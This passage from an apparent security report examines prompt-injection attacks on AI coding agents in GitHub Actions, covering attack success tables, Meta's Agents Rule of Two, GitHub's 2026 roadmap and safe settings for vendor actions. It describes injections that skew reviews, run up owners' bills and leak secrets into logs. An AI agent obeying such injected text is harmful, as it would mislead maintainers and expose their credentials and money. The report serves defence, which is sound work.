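When the three controls are combined, an attack has to get past all of them. Skewing a review through pull-request text requires no token, shell or configuration file, and neither does running up the owner's bill. With Claude Opus 4.7, one pull request meant to run up the bill cost the owner $1.11, and even a refusal cost $0.32. A hundred of them would cost between $32 and $111 in model fees, and the attacker would need only a GitHub account. An input-size limit or a spending cap would help more against this attack than hiding another credential.

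The author filter scored zero partly because all nine attacks the team chose came from people outside the trusted list, whom the filter always refuses. The team didn't test the two attacks through issues, or any case in which a trusted person starts the agent on outside text. The filter also wouldn't stop a hostile configuration file that somebody had already merged.

Many public projects would probably lose more than one task in five to the author filter, because it refuses automatic reviews to outsiders. A project that gets most of its contributions from outsiders would lose most of its automatic reviews.

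Stopping the agent from merging code, as in the last row, removes a serious risk, but the table doesn't measure that benefit because none of the nine attacks needed a merge to count as successful. Four aimed only to produce a misleading review, which a person might then rely on. The table also counts kinds of attack, each in a workflow where it had already worked, so six successes out of nine does not mean an attacker has a two-thirds chance of succeeding.

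### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October that year, offers a simple test for combining these controls. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta proposes the rule as a precaution until researchers can make agents reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* says that if a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Microsoft recommends the same rule for AI workflows.

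A typical public labeller breaks the rule for much the same reasons that it has the lethal trifecta. Its maintainers can't exclude strangers, so they have to remove one of the other two properties.

Suppose the provider's key sits behind a restricted proxy and the agent has a token that can write to issues but can't read anything private. Whether the agent now passes depends on whether that token counts as access to a sensitive system. The token in the Nx title check might not have seemed to count.

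The agent more clearly satisfies the rule if a separate script attaches the label, as in the redesigned labeller. But the rule applies to one session at a time, so an agent can satisfy it and still cause harm that spreads to other jobs. Cline's agent could have satisfied it with its API key behind a proxy, but its shell could still have poisoned the cache that the release workflow used.

Meta's text says only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences, so a diagram that Conffab reproduces overstates the protection by marking every pair of properties as "safe".

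A common objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. Meta's own opening example is an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies. An agent that fixes reported bugs in a private project also needs all three. Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule limits what an agent can do and that adding a person shifts the burden to the user, an approach it says is known to fail.

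The objection is fair, but the combination is just as dangerous. If the email assistant asked for approval only before writing to a new recipient, the owner would have fewer decisions to make than if they had to approve every step. An attacker could still use an approved recipient, so how much this helps depends on who is approved and what the inbox contains.

### GitHub's 2026 security roadmap

In its roadmap of 26 March 2026, GitHub promised to build several of these controls into Actions. The table compares the roadmap's targets with their status in early December.

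| Promised control | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfiles, which fix the exact version of each action | General release within 6 months | Generally available on 28 October |
| Rules on who and what may start a workflow | General release within 6 months | Public preview from June |
| Scoped secrets | General release within 6 months | Missing from GitHub's mid-2026 list of shipped changes, with no later release evident |
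| Outbound firewall | Public preview in 6 to 9 months | Technical preview that logged traffic without blocking it |

GitHub (2026) described lockfiles as protection against an action whose code changes after a maintainer has reviewed it. Lockfiles don't affect what a reviewed agent does with untrusted text.

Scoped secrets would tie a credential to a particular branch, environment or workflow, so a new or altered workflow would not receive it. This would have made the November campaign harder, because its attackers sometimes added a new workflow to collect secrets. Scoping would help less against prompt injection, where the attacker misleads an agent in the workflow that is supposed to have the credential. A maintainer could still use scoping to keep every other secret from that workflow.

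GitHub plans to run the firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the machine could not switch it off. Its rules would cover domains, address ranges and types of web request. The roadmap lists no rules for individual repositories, so a runner allowed to post to GitHub might still publish a secret there. In the preview, GitHub could only record such traffic, and it described blocking as future work. Its nine-month target for a public preview runs until late December.

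The rules on events also led to the default block on `pull_request_target`. GitHub first scheduled enforcement for 2 November, then moved it to 2 December and planned two two-hour trial blocks. Houwing notes that many of the year's new protections are optional for existing organisations, so an older project may have few of them.

### Settings for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google actions

The three vendors' actions need different precautions, because they start from different defaults. The table draws mainly on Wiz's advice.

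| Action | Who can start it by default | What to change or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | People and bots with write access | Don't admit all users or all bots, and keep full output off in public repositories |
| OpenAI's Codex action | People and bots with write access | Don't admit all users or all bots, and name any bot that needs access |
| Google's Gemini action | Anyone whose action triggers the workflow | Add a check on the author, and keep debugging output off in public repositories |

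When a labeller has to let strangers trigger it, Anthropic's advice to keep permissions very limited makes sense for the other two actions too. Isbarov and colleagues note that Google's documentation offers `pull_request_target` for reviewing outside contributions, but with a security warning. Maintainers also need versions that include the fixes for Claude's file-reading flaw and for the flaw that caused Gemini's command list to be ignored.

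The output settings matter because a log can leak a secret even when the model refuses to reveal it. In Wiz's test, Claude recognised the secrets in a file only after reading it, by which time the full log had recorded the contents. In November, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a feature that scans workflow logs for secrets. The scan starts after the run finishes and looks for known patterns, so it can alert an owner to a leaked key but is likely to miss one that the agent has disguised.
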